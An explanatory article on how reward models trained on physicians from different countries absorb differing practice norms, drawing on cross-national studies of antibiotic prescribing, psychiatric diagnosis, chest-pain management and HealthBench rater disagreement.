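# What a reward model learns when its raters come from countries with different professional standards

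## What is a reward model, and how do raters' professional standards get into it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on people's judgements of AI answers, then use its scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can tell which of two answers to an open question is better, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one.

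Raters are the people who judge the answers, and a reward model's pool is all the raters whose judgements go into it. Raters with professional training bring their profession's standards to those judgements. Doctors, for example, follow practice norms, which are what the profession in a given country or school treats as the right thing to do in a given kind of case. These norms vary, so a pool of doctors from many countries holds several standards, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

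### The cough example

An adult who has been coughing for a few days asks a chatbot what to do. There are three candidate answers:

- N: no antibiotic.
- D: a prescription to fill only if symptoms persist.
- P: an antibiotic now.

Suppose the raters are doctors from three countries. In the restrictive country, the practice norm is to rank N first, D second and P last. In the prescribing country, the norm is the reverse. In the delaying country, doctors rank D first and may rank either N or P second. These countries are invented. Real countries do differ in how doctors prescribe for coughs, but none is as uniform as these three.

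### From judgements to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) is the classic account of the procedure. It describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. The team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36 pairs) and trained a reward model to predict which answer in a pair a rater would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. No human judged these answers, so this step relied on whatever standard the reward model had learned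 from the rankings.

Such comparisons remain the most common form of feedback. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual interfaces, which are a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", or an eight-point scale without ties. Before training, developers often reduce ratings on either scale to a choice of winner. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so it may still be wrong. A doctor from the restrictive country who sees only D and P will choose D, even though she thinks both are wrong.

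The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. Write r(N) and r(P) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a rater prefers N to P is then

$$\Pr(N \text{ beats } P)=\frac{e^{r(N)}}{e^{r(N)}+e^{r(P)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(N)-r(P))}}$$

If N scores 2 and P scores 1, the formula gives N a 73% chance of being chosen; if the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training starts from the recorded choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable. If raters chose N over P in 60 of 100 comparisons, and no other comparisons affect the two scores, the best-fitting gap between them is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Only the gap affects the predictions, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward model as an absolute measuring device.

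A rater can also score each answer separately, for example from 1 to 5. Developers may fit a model to the scores directly, or pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and treat the pair as a comparison. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) argues for collecting more than one form of feedback, because comparisons tend to favour assertive answers and hide fine differences of opinion that scores preserve.

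The newest of the three forms is the rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Another language model usually does the marking and decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that combines the marks into one reward between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

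Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Weights are positive for desirable features and negative for faults. A rubric for the cough might have three criteria: the answer explains that most coughs clear up without treatment (+5), it lists warning signs (+3), and it recommends an antibiotic now (−4). A version of N that gives the explanation but omits the warning signs scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75. A version of P that lists the warning signs without the explanation scores 3/12, or 0.25. A doctor from the prescribing country might give the last criterion a weight of +4 instead of −4. N would then fall to 0.42 and P would rise to 0.58, reversing their order.

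Rubrics have spread because they extend reinforcement learning to questions with no checkable answer, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. It can be hard to tell whose judgment a rubric reflects. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific prompt, based on a reference answer. Any practice norm in the reference answer can pass into the criteria without a doctor having considered any of them.

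### From scores to behaviour

The last step of training can magnify a small difference in score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the result for an idealised language model that can adopt any mixture of answers:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The chance of giving answer y to prompt x after training depends on the chance before training, π_base, and on the score r. The developer sets β, which controls how far training can move the language model from its earlier behaviour to raise the score. Suppose the model at first gave N and P equally often, and a 60–40 split among raters produced a score gap of 0.41 in favour of N. With β at 1, N becomes one and a half times as likely as P, which matches the split. With β at 10, the odds are about 58 to 1, so patients receive N rather than P 98%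 of the time, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

### Whose standards enter

Preference data are judgements that people make under instructions, under time pressure and in a cultural context, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and two reasonable raters may differ. The choice of raters and the instructions therefore both matter. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that the researchers wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. To test how far the learned preferences carried over to other people, they divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for raters whose judgements had been in the training data. The small drop is reassuring about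 OpenAI's pool, but OpenAI had recruited and instructed everyone in it, so the test provides little evidence about a pool of doctors who trained under different norms.

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians across 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics and evaluation criteria and uses it to inform how ChatGPT responds to health questions. The physicians checked, among other things, whether the advice fit the local healthcare context, so OpenAI knows that good advice varies with place. But it does not explain in the announcement what happens when physicians from two countries disagree about the same answer. Developers also use AI systems as judges, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown.

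### Three kinds of disagreement

In the InstructGPT project, two raters agreed about 73% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show why they disagreed the rest of the time, and different reasons for disagreement affect a reward model very differently.

Some disagreement is random error. For example, a tired doctor who favours N might click on P by mistake. Such errors tend to cancel out as judgements accumulate.

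Two raters differ in strictness when one scores every answer lower than the other does, but both rank the answers in the same order. For example, one doctor scores N, D and P at 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and a stricter colleague scores them at 6, 4 and 1. If the doctors compare the answers in pairs instead, they make the same choices, because both prefer N to D and D to P.

With a norm difference, the order itself changes because the raters apply different standards. A doctor from the restrictive country puts N first and P last, a doctor from the prescribing country does the opposite, and each would give the same ranking if asked again. N and P are a contested pair, meaning that groups of raters systematically disagree about their order. Collecting more judgements from the same pool gives a more precise measure of the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

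*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a study of physicians who marked AI health answers against rubric criteria, uses three terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. "Level noise" is a steady difference in leniency, "occasion noise" is one person's inconsistency over time, and "pattern noise" is variation in how individuals respond to particular cases. Differences in professional norms fall under pattern noise, but so do personal quirks unrelated to country. To separate the two, a researcher has to know where the raters come from and have several of them judge the same answer. Developers often lack such data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons, for example, were judged by only one contractor each because of cost.

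### Hidden context

A reward model usually receives only the prompt and the answer, even when the developer knows each rater's country. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example. Another is the criterion the rater used, which becomes hidden when a developer merges comparisons judged on helpfulness with comparisons judged on harmlessness and drops the labels that distinguish them. Random error also fits the definition if one treats the rater's momentary state as the missing information.

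Their example is a chatbot that advises American school leavers on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers without details of the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information they depend on.

In the cough example, the hidden context is the country. If 60% of the raters come from the restrictive country and 40% from the prescribing country, and every doctor always follows the local norm, N beats P in 60% of comparisons. N would also win 60% of comparisons if the doctors all came from one country, were all unsure, and each chose N six times in ten. A reward model that fits the comparisons gives the two answers the same gap of 0.41 in both cases, so you can't tell from the scores whether the raters followed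 two firm, opposed standards or were all unsure.

### Error or information

Whether that loss matters depends on how one interprets disagreement between raters, and researchers have two traditions for this. The older one assumes that every item has a single correct label. Its founding method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together, and later versions also account for the difficulty of each item. If most doctors in the pool come from the restrictive country, such a method would tend to treat N as correct and doctors from the prescribing country as unreliable raters.

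The other tradition treats disagreement as information. In their work on CrowdTruth, Aroyo and Welty disputed seven "myths" of data labelling, including the belief that each item has one truth. They traced disagreement to ambiguous material and vague guidelines as well as to differences between raters. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then studied judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, a task that researchers had considered objective. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), the disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. Plank named the phenomenon "human label variation" in 2022. Proponents of perspectivism, a programme associated with Cabitza and Basile among others, go further and ask developers to keep the differing judgements instead of merging them into one label.

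The evidence from preference data supports the second tradition, up to a point. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of two public datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, with pure error accounting for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. But a judgement can be sincere, stable and common throughout a country and still be bad for patients, so ruling out error does not establish that the model should learn both views. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical test of whether a labelling task behaves as if there were one shared truth or several individual ones. Standard RLHF assumes one shared truth from the start and, as Halpern and colleagues observe, treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of that truth.

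### What could come out

If the pool holds several standards, training on it could have at least five outcomes. The reward model might learn an average, scoring each answer by the mean value the groups place on it, so that a few doctors' strong objection to P could outweigh a mild liking for it among many. It might learn the majority's standard and rank the answers as if the minority had not judged them. Or it might favour a compromise answer that few raters rank last, even if it is not most raters' first choice. In the cough example, that answer is D. There is a mathematical reason to expect such results in some pools, since Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda score, the average chance that raters prefer an answer to another drawn from the candidates.

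N and P may also receive nearly equal scores when opposing groups of doctors balance. The formula for the last training step then leaves their relative chances almost unchanged, so the chatbot's choice between them would come from its earlier training rather than from the doctors' rankings.

Finally, the standard might change with the prompt. The reward model does not receive the rater's country, but it does receive the patient's question, and the language or a medicine's brand name can reveal the country. If doctors mostly judge questions from their own patients, a reward model could learn to prefer N for a cough described in one language and P for the same cough described in another.

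## How differently do clinicians in different countries treat the same case?

Real countries are less uniform than the three in the cough example, and the differences between them are hard to measure. If doctors in one country prescribe more antibiotics than doctors in another, the doctors may have different norms, or their patients may be sicker. The simplest way to tell is to give doctors in several countries the same case. Psychiatrists began doing this in the 1960s, when the hospital statistics of Britain and the United States had diverged so much that they were hard to believe.

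### The US–UK Diagnostic Project

The psychiatrist J. Crawford Little (1969) noted in *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry* that the rate of first admissions to hospital for schizophrenia was about 50% higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while the rate for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times higher in England and Wales. Either the two populations had different illnesses or their psychiatrists gave the same illnesses different names. The second explanation had a precedent. Americans had seemed to suffer from emphysema and the British from chronic bronchitis, until researchers from both countries found that doctors were using two names for one condition.

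The US–UK Diagnostic Project, a team of psychiatrists working in New York and London, studied whether differences in diagnosis between the two countries came from the clinicians or the patients. Cooper and colleagues (1969) compared consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital. The project's psychiatrists diagnosed all the patients independently of the hospital staff. Their diagnoses differed less between the two hospitals than the staff's did, so some of the gap came from the staff. But the team concluded that the patients also differed. In *Cross-national study of diagnosis of mental disorders*, Gurland, Fleiss and colleagues (1970) found that New York staff tended to diagnose patients of all kinds with schizophrenia, except those with addictions or organic disease. London staff diagnosed some kinds of patient mainly with schizophrenia and others mainly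 with mood disorders.

The project used videotape so that psychiatrists in both countries could assess the same patients. In *Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, Kendell and colleagues (1971) showed diagnostic interviews with three American and five English patients to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and much of what they called mania, neurosis and personality disorder. In *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, Copeland, Cooper and colleagues (1971) used three taped interviews to compare psychiatrists who had trained in different British centres, and also compared the results with American ones. The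 figure most often quoted from this work is for a single patient, whom 69% of the American psychiatrists and 2% of the British ones diagnosed with schizophrenia. That patient is an extreme case, and a handful of tapes can't show how often such a gap would arise in an ordinary clinic.

Little cites a 1968 study in which American and British psychiatrists ranked the signs and symptoms needed for a diagnosis of schizophrenia in much the same order. This suggests that their disagreement about which patients had schizophrenia did not come from different definitions of it.

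The project also found a partial remedy. Its psychiatrists used a standard interview with about 500 items to rate, and trained for some time before using it. In the sections on the more common symptoms, the average correlation between two observers' ratings was 0.84. *The psychiatric interview* (Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas, 2012) reports that the project showed a structured interview and shared diagnostic criteria could minimise the national differences. That finding helped bring about DSM-III, the American diagnostic manual of 1980, which replaced loose descriptions with lists of criteria.

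### Shared criteria without agreement

Half a century later, psychiatrists who share a diagnostic manual still disagree a great deal. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, recruited 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries, 15 in Europe and 4 in South America. All 19 countries officially use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. The researchers wrote or adapted nine cases, had local psychiatrists translate them, and gave each doctor two of them at random, with a list of 30 possible diagnoses.

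Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, since two doctors choosing at random, with the overall frequency of each diagnosis kept as it was, would match 13% of the time. The researchers' measure, Krippendorff's alpha, removes the luck:

$$\alpha=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.549-0.131}{1-0.131}\approx 0.48$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and by the usual convention anything below 0.67 is poor.

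Agreement varied widely between cases. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors gave the same diagnosis. On another case, they split almost evenly between a personality disorder (45%) and schizophrenia (43%), and on a third between obsessive–compulsive disorder (41%) and schizophrenia (37%). These two cases are the clinical equivalent of contested pairs, because most doctors chose one of two diagnoses. Experience made no significant difference, so the splits don't seem to be beginners' errors. Boberg and colleagues suggest that doctors give different weight to the same symptoms, for example by focusing on an obsession and overlooking a sign of psychosis that should take precedence under ICD-10.

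The study provides limited evidence about differences between countries, because its analysis pools all the doctors without separating national from personal disagreement, and because nobody told the doctors to work through the criteria systematically. The US–UK project narrowed its gap by using criteria and a structured interview together, whereas Boberg and colleagues observed what happens when doctors share a manual and use it in their usual way.

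### One patient with chest pain, three countries

*Country differences in the diagnosis and management of coronary heart disease* (von dem Knesebeck, Bönte and colleagues, 2008) compared 384 primary care doctors, 128 each from Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every doctor watched a video of an actor portraying typical symptoms of coronary heart disease, including chest pressure that worsened with exertion and eased with rest. The actor also pressed a clenched fist to the breastbone, a gesture doctors learn to associate with heart pain.

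The script was the same in every country. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age and social class in a balanced design, so that these could not explain differences between countries. They also varied race in the American and British versions. They chose doctors at random from local lists, showed them the video in their own practices during working hours, and asked what they would do if the patient were theirs.

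| What the doctors would do | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention coronary heart disease as a possible diagnosis | 74% | 88% | 95% |
| Order a test for it | 39% | 80% | 89% |
| Prescribe suitable medication before any test results | 17% | 48% | 67% |
| Refer to a cardiologist or specialist facility | 19% | 31% | 10% |
| Refer to another medical professional | 52% | 30% | 5% |
| Advise the patient about smoking | 9% | 55% | 32% |
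| See the patient again after (average) | 5.7 days | 13.1 days | 11.3 days |

American doctors do the most testing and prescribing, and German doctors the least, but the order changes for referrals, and the Germans want to see the patient again in half the time. So the doctors seem to have different plans for the same chest pain. An American would start treatment at once, while a German would more often refer the patient to a colleague and follow up within the week. A doctor's country therefore affects which course of action she chooses as well as how cautious she is, and this kind of variation can become a difference in norms when doctors rank advice.

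The study sampled only one or a few regions in each country, such as Massachusetts in the United States. The German interviews took place about three years after the others, and the German doctors watched a dubbed American video. Fewer of them found the patient typical of their own practice (81%, against 91% in the other two countries). This may explain some of the gap in diagnosis, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 percentage points in prescribing.

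### Decisions about real patients

A video experiment records what doctors say they would do. In *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt (2021) reviewed experiments in which researchers describe or show an invented patient and change one feature at a time. They cite validation studies in which such cases captured doctors' intentions and behaviour better than medical records did, partly because busy doctors don't write everything down. But they rated only 10 of the 21 studies they found as good, and few of the studies had checked whether the invented patients were believable. Evidence from real decisions is therefore useful too.

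When researchers compare diagnoses of real patients across countries, they have to adjust for differences between the patients. *Demographic and clinical characteristics of participants*, which describes a genetic study of psychosis in Africa, reports that among people with a psychotic disorder, 75.5% of those recruited in Ethiopia had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or unspecified psychosis. The figure in Uganda was 44.4%, and bipolar disorder was much more common there. These percentages alone don't show whether the doctors differed, even though the difference resembles the transatlantic gap of the 1960s, because the two groups were different people recruited at different sites.

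The best-known adjusted figures are for cough, the complaint in the earlier example. *Variation in antibiotic prescribing and its impact on recovery in patients with acute cough in primary care* (Butler, Hood and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,402 adults who saw a doctor in one of 14 research networks in 13 European countries. The doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and what they prescribed, and the patients kept diaries for four weeks. Overall, 53% of patients received an antibiotic, but the share ranged from 20% in one network to nearly 90% in another.

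On a scale from 0 to 100, the average severity of patients' symptoms at the first visit was 19 in the Spanish and Italian networks and 38 in the Swedish one. The researchers therefore estimated each network's odds of prescribing for patients with the same symptoms, age and medical history. The odds were 0.18 times the average in the Norwegian network and 11.2 times in the Slovak one. A patient with a 53% chance of getting an antibiotic in an average network would have about a 17% chance in the Norwegian network and a 93% chance in the Slovak one. Adjusting for these differences between patients did not narrow the gap. The invented restrictive and prescribing countries exaggerate the real gap, but not by much.

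Decisions at the end of life vary just as widely. The Ethicus study (Sprung, Cohen and colleagues, 2003) covered 4,248 patients who died or had their treatment limited in 37 intensive care units in 17 countries. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining treatment from 5% of these patients in one country and from 69% in another. The share who died after a failed attempt at resuscitation ranged from 5% to 48%. The patient's age, diagnosis and time in the unit affected the decision to limit treatment, as did geography and religion. The study averaged only about two units per country, so some of the national figures may reflect the practice of a single hospital.

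### How much of the variation is national?

Even when countries differ widely, clinicians within each country can differ more. In *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) asked 585 clinicians how they assess depression, including the share of patients for whom they use a rating scale or an unstructured interview. Most worked in the United Kingdom, the United States, Sweden or the Netherlands. A statistical model attributed 84.8% of the variance in their answers to differences between individuals, 7.4% to differences between countries, and 7.8% to differences between professions within a country.

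Taken at face value, the split means that a clinician's country is a poor guide to how she works. A country's average typically differs from the overall average by only about 30% as much as one clinician differs from colleagues in the same profession and country (the square root of 7.4/84.8), so the four countries overlap almost entirely.

It would be a mistake to conclude that national differences are small whenever their share of the variance is small. Take the chest-pain video, where 17% of German, 48% of British and 67% of American doctors would prescribe at once. The mean is 44%, and the share of the variance that lies between countries is

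$$\frac{\left[(0.17-0.44)^2+(0.48-0.44)^2+(0.67-0.44)^2\right]/3}{0.44\times 0.56}\approx 0.17$$

So country accounts for only 17% of the variance in prescribing, although an American doctor is four times as likely to prescribe as a German one. Even for the taped patient whom 69% of American and 2% of British psychiatrists called schizophrenic, country would account for only about half of the variance, assuming equal numbers of each. The other half would come from disagreement between psychiatrists in the same country, mostly the Americans.

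The 84.8% also needs careful interpretation because it is a remainder. Each clinician described her own practice once, so the model could not separate her personal habits from the patients she sees, the rules of her clinic or errors in her memory, and all of these count as "individual".

A Dutch study could make that separation. *Inter-doctor variations in the assessment of functional incapacities by insurance physicians* (Schellart, Mulders and colleagues, 2011) analysed 83,755 assessments of people on long-term sick leave by 196 doctors, an average of more than 400 each. After allowing for the clients' age, diagnosis and other characteristics, it found that differences between doctors accounted for about 6% of the variation in two of the outcomes and 12% in the third, a score for how much the person could no longer do. Differences between regional offices accounted for about 1% at most.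 The doctors all worked for one agency, under the same laws and with the same 106-item list of abilities, yet some were consistently more generous than others. Their background and opinions explained almost none of the variation between them. The Dutch 6–12% is not directly comparable with the 84.8% from the depression survey because the percentages are shares of different totals. Most of the Dutch total consists of differences between clients.

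The depression survey has other limits here. It did not give the clinicians the same case to consider. The researchers recruited through social media, mailing lists and a paid survey site, and the mix of psychologists, nurses, physicians and others varied from country to country. Four Western countries are too few to estimate a national share with any precision, and a share for methods of assessing depression cannot be used to estimate one for antibiotics.

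A small national share of the variance can still matter when many clinicians' judgements are combined, because individual differences average out and national differences don't. If the survey's figures held for a group of 100 clinicians from one country, and we ignore profession, the individual part of the variance in the group's average would shrink from 84.8 to about 0.8, while the national part would stay at 7.4. Nationality can therefore account for most of the difference between two large groups even when it explains little of the difference between two clinicians.

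### Why practice differs

Some national differences are written into official guidance. The essay *Is schizophrenia disappearing?* describes how diagnosis in the US and Europe diverged again after 1980. DSM-III treated manic and depressive symptoms as grounds for ruling out schizophrenia. ICD-9, which other countries were using, kept the older approach, and in 1981 Norway's health director advised doctors to give more weight to the basic symptoms of schizophrenia than to mania or depression. A Norwegian and an American psychiatrist could each have followed their own country's guidance and given the same patient different diagnoses.

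Guidelines and drug supply also affect treatment. In the cough study, amoxicillin made up 83% of the antibiotics prescribed in the English network and 3% in the Norwegian one, because Norwegian guidelines favour an older penicillin that acts on fewer kinds of bacteria. Some older antibiotics are unavailable in some European countries, so a doctor there who agreed with the Norwegian guidelines might be unable to follow them.

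The law can determine how clinicians treat a dying patient. Under an Israeli law of 2005, doctors may withhold a ventilator from a dying patient who doesn't want one, but may not switch off a ventilator that is already running continuously. Many other countries treat the two acts as equivalent.

Time and money also affect how doctors treat the same case. Doctors told von dem Knesebeck and colleagues that they had an average of 18 minutes for a routine consultation in the United States, 10 in the United Kingdom and 5.5 in Germany. The countries ranked in the same order for the number of extra questions doctors would have asked the patient (8.7, 5.5 and 3.1). A doctor with 5.5 minutes has good reason to ask few questions and see the patient again in six days. The researchers also point to payment, since doctors may do more when doing more earns them more.

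However, the experiment can't show which of these causes is responsible. Consultation times, payment and medical schools all differ between the countries, and the study admitted only doctors who had trained in the country where they practised. Including doctors who had trained in Germany but worked in Massachusetts would have helped separate the effects of training from those of working conditions.

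The evidence for the effects of training and professional fashion is better in psychiatry, because different clinicians can read the same records. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, staff had diagnosed schizophrenia in 28% of a sample of patients from 1932–1941 and in 77% of a sample from 1947–1956. When 16 American-trained psychiatrists later reread the records, they diagnosed it in 42% of the earlier patients and 47% of the later ones. The patients had hardly changed, but the staff's definition of schizophrenia had become much broader, within one city and one health system. A British-trained psychiatrist reading the same records diagnosed schizophrenia in 31% of the earlier patients and 19% of the later ones.

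A doctor's own culture can affect even how they observe symptoms. Little retells the story of a Latin American trainee who noted "blunted" emotion and withdrawal in an English-speaking patient and diagnosed schizophrenia. The senior psychiatrist saw the same patient as tense and reserved, with ordinary self-control.

These studies capture patients' wishes less well than any other cause of the differences between countries. An actor on a screen doesn't ask for an antibiotic or refuse a referral. If patients in one country expect a prescription and patients in another are wary of one, an experiment with a fixed script will miss that influence, except where it has already shaped doctors' habits.

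### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Not all of these differences are mistakes. In 1973 the American physician John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that surgeons' rates of removing children's tonsils varied more than tenfold between neighbouring parts of Vermont, although the children were much alike. Wennberg later called variation unwarranted if neither patients' illnesses or preferences nor medical evidence could explain it, and most researchers now use his distinction.

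John Wennberg sorted care into three categories. Effective care has benefits that clearly outweigh its harms, so nearly everyone who needs it should get it, and variation in its use is a failure. Preference-sensitive care involves a choice between reasonable options, and its rates should depend on what well-informed patients want. Supply-sensitive care, such as repeat visits and hospital stays, tends to increase with the number of doctors and beds.

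In this sense, much of the variation in prescribing for coughs is unwarranted. Butler and colleagues adjusted for symptoms and found that patients recovered at about the same rate with or without antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because the doctors chose who got antibiotics, but it doesn't support treating nine in ten patients. Differences in the choice of drug can be warranted, because bacteria resist different antibiotics in different places. A Norwegian and an English doctor can therefore prescribe different drugs and both be right.

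Doctors' responses to the chest-pain video also show both kinds of difference. Seeing the patient again within a week may be sensible where consultations are short. A local justification is much harder to find for the 26% of German doctors who didn't mention coronary heart disease when shown its typical symptoms. Some differences in judgement are simply bias. Sheringham and colleagues describe a Dutch experiment in which paediatricians' unprompted judgements about autism depended on the child's ethnic background. The bias disappeared when the researchers prompted the doctors to consider autism, which is good evidence that it had never been a deliberate standard.

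Critics accept the distinction between warranted and unwarranted variation in principle but doubt that researchers can apply it. Mercuri and Gafni (2011), in *Medical practice variations*, reviewed the literature and found no agreed way to tell the two apart. Researchers rarely measure what patients want, and the evidence on many treatments is limited, so they can call a difference unwarranted merely because nobody has explained it.

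The objection is serious in psychiatric diagnosis, where there is often no outside test of which country is right. Boberg and colleagues found that 66% of the doctors' answers matched reference diagnoses from a panel of experts, but they describe those diagnoses as informed points of comparison, not as the truth. Agreement among clinicians would not show that a diagnosis is right either. Nordgaard and colleagues describe a 27-year-old man whose answers in a fully structured interview led to a diagnosis of major depression. In that interview he denied that anyone had put thoughts into his head. In a freer conversation he explained that some of his thoughts came from God, and the researchers concluded that he probably had a disorder related to schizophrenia. Other clinicians using the structured interview might all have agreed on depression and missed that disorder.

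Still, the choice of label has consequences that can be studied. Critics of the broad American concept of schizophrenia argued in the 1970s that it led doctors to overlook mania and so give patients the wrong treatment. The American profession narrowed its definition in 1980, partly for that reason. The standard it had used for a generation turned out to be at least partly wrong.

Evidence is less useful in intensive care, because no trial can establish whether a doctor should switch off a ventilator when the patient will die either way. A doctor in Israel who refuses to do so is also obeying the law. But the decision is preference-sensitive in Wennberg's sense, meaning that it should depend on the patient's preferences. If the decision depends on the religion of whichever doctor is on duty, the variation is unwarranted even if the law allows every choice.

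## Do clinicians also disagree when they judge AI answers?

The doctors in the cough and chest-pain studies were deciding what to do for a patient. A rater judges advice that somebody else has written, and doctors may agree about that more often. A doctor who would prescribe an antibiotic herself might still accept an answer that recommends waiting. But a rater also has less information, because she reads a few paragraphs and can't examine the patient or ask a question.

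### HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart, describes HealthBench's conversations as broad and globally framed. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and a language model uses them to grade answers. To check the model's grading, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met each criterion.

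Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often on cases about seeking more context (30%), followed by emergency referrals (26%), and least often on cases about hedging (19%).

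To find where the variation came from, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

$$y=\mu+a_{\text{physician}}+b_{\text{criterion}}+\varepsilon$$

Here y is 1 if the physician marks the criterion as met and 0 if not, μ is the overall average, a is the physician's general leniency, b is how easily answers meet the criterion, and ε is everything else. Physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance, criteria for 15.8%, and the residual, ε, for the other 81.8%.

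The 2.4% means these physicians differed little in strictness. Their strictness had a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so a fairly lenient physician would mark a typical criterion as met 82% of the time and a fairly strict one 69%. Seven physicians had unusual marking patterns, but removing their votes changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

### How a national norm can hide in the residual

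A physician's nationality could explain more than 2.4% of the variance, because the term a captures only the physician's average across all cases. A norm that changes the verdict in some cases hardly moves that average, so most of its effect ends up in the residual.

Suppose the physicians are split evenly between two countries, and national norms determine their judgments in 10% of the cases. In those cases, everyone from one country marks the criterion as met and everyone from the other marks it as not met. The two countries' averages then differ by 10 percentage points, so each physician's average is 5 points from the overall mean. The variance between physicians is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance in the HealthBench data is about 0.18, so the physician share would be 1.4%, less than the share Borgohain and Mariathas found.

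Yet the norm would cause a lot of disagreement. Two physicians picked at random would come from different countries half the time, so the norm would make them disagree in 5% of all cases, which is more than a fifth of the disagreement in HealthBench. If the norm made one country's physicians stricter in half of the contested cases and more lenient in the rest, the two countries' averages would be equal. The physician share would be zero, though physicians would disagree just as often.

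A norm that always concerned the same criterion, such as when to send a patient to hospital, would be easier to find. When the researchers added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, it accounted for roughly 8% of the total variance, more than three times the share for general leniency. This was about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion, and the residual did not change. National norms could account for part of this 8%, but so could personal habits.

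The HealthBench data can't separate the two. The physicians appear only as anonymous codes, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not group them by country. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians marked the answer, too few to show whether many colleagues shared either one's view. No physician marked the same case twice, so the residual also includes an unknown amount of inconsistency in each physician's own judgments. That amount could be large, since in a study they cite, pathologists who looked again at biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

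The marking task also misses some of what doctors may disagree about. A doctor from the prescribing country in the cough example could agree that an answer meets the criterion "advises against antibiotics" and still think the advice is bad. Her objection would affect which criteria she wrote and how she weighted them, but the markings record neither. HealthBench calls the criteria in this dataset "consensus criteria", so the dataset probably leaves out the criteria physicians dispute most. Not every criterion will suit every country either, and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) presents a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for use in Japan.

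### Missing information

Physicians had separately sorted some of the HealthBench questions by kind of uncertainty. In some questions, the user had left out relevant facts or written ambiguously. In others, the facts were clear, but medicine has no settled answer. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement in 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
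|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

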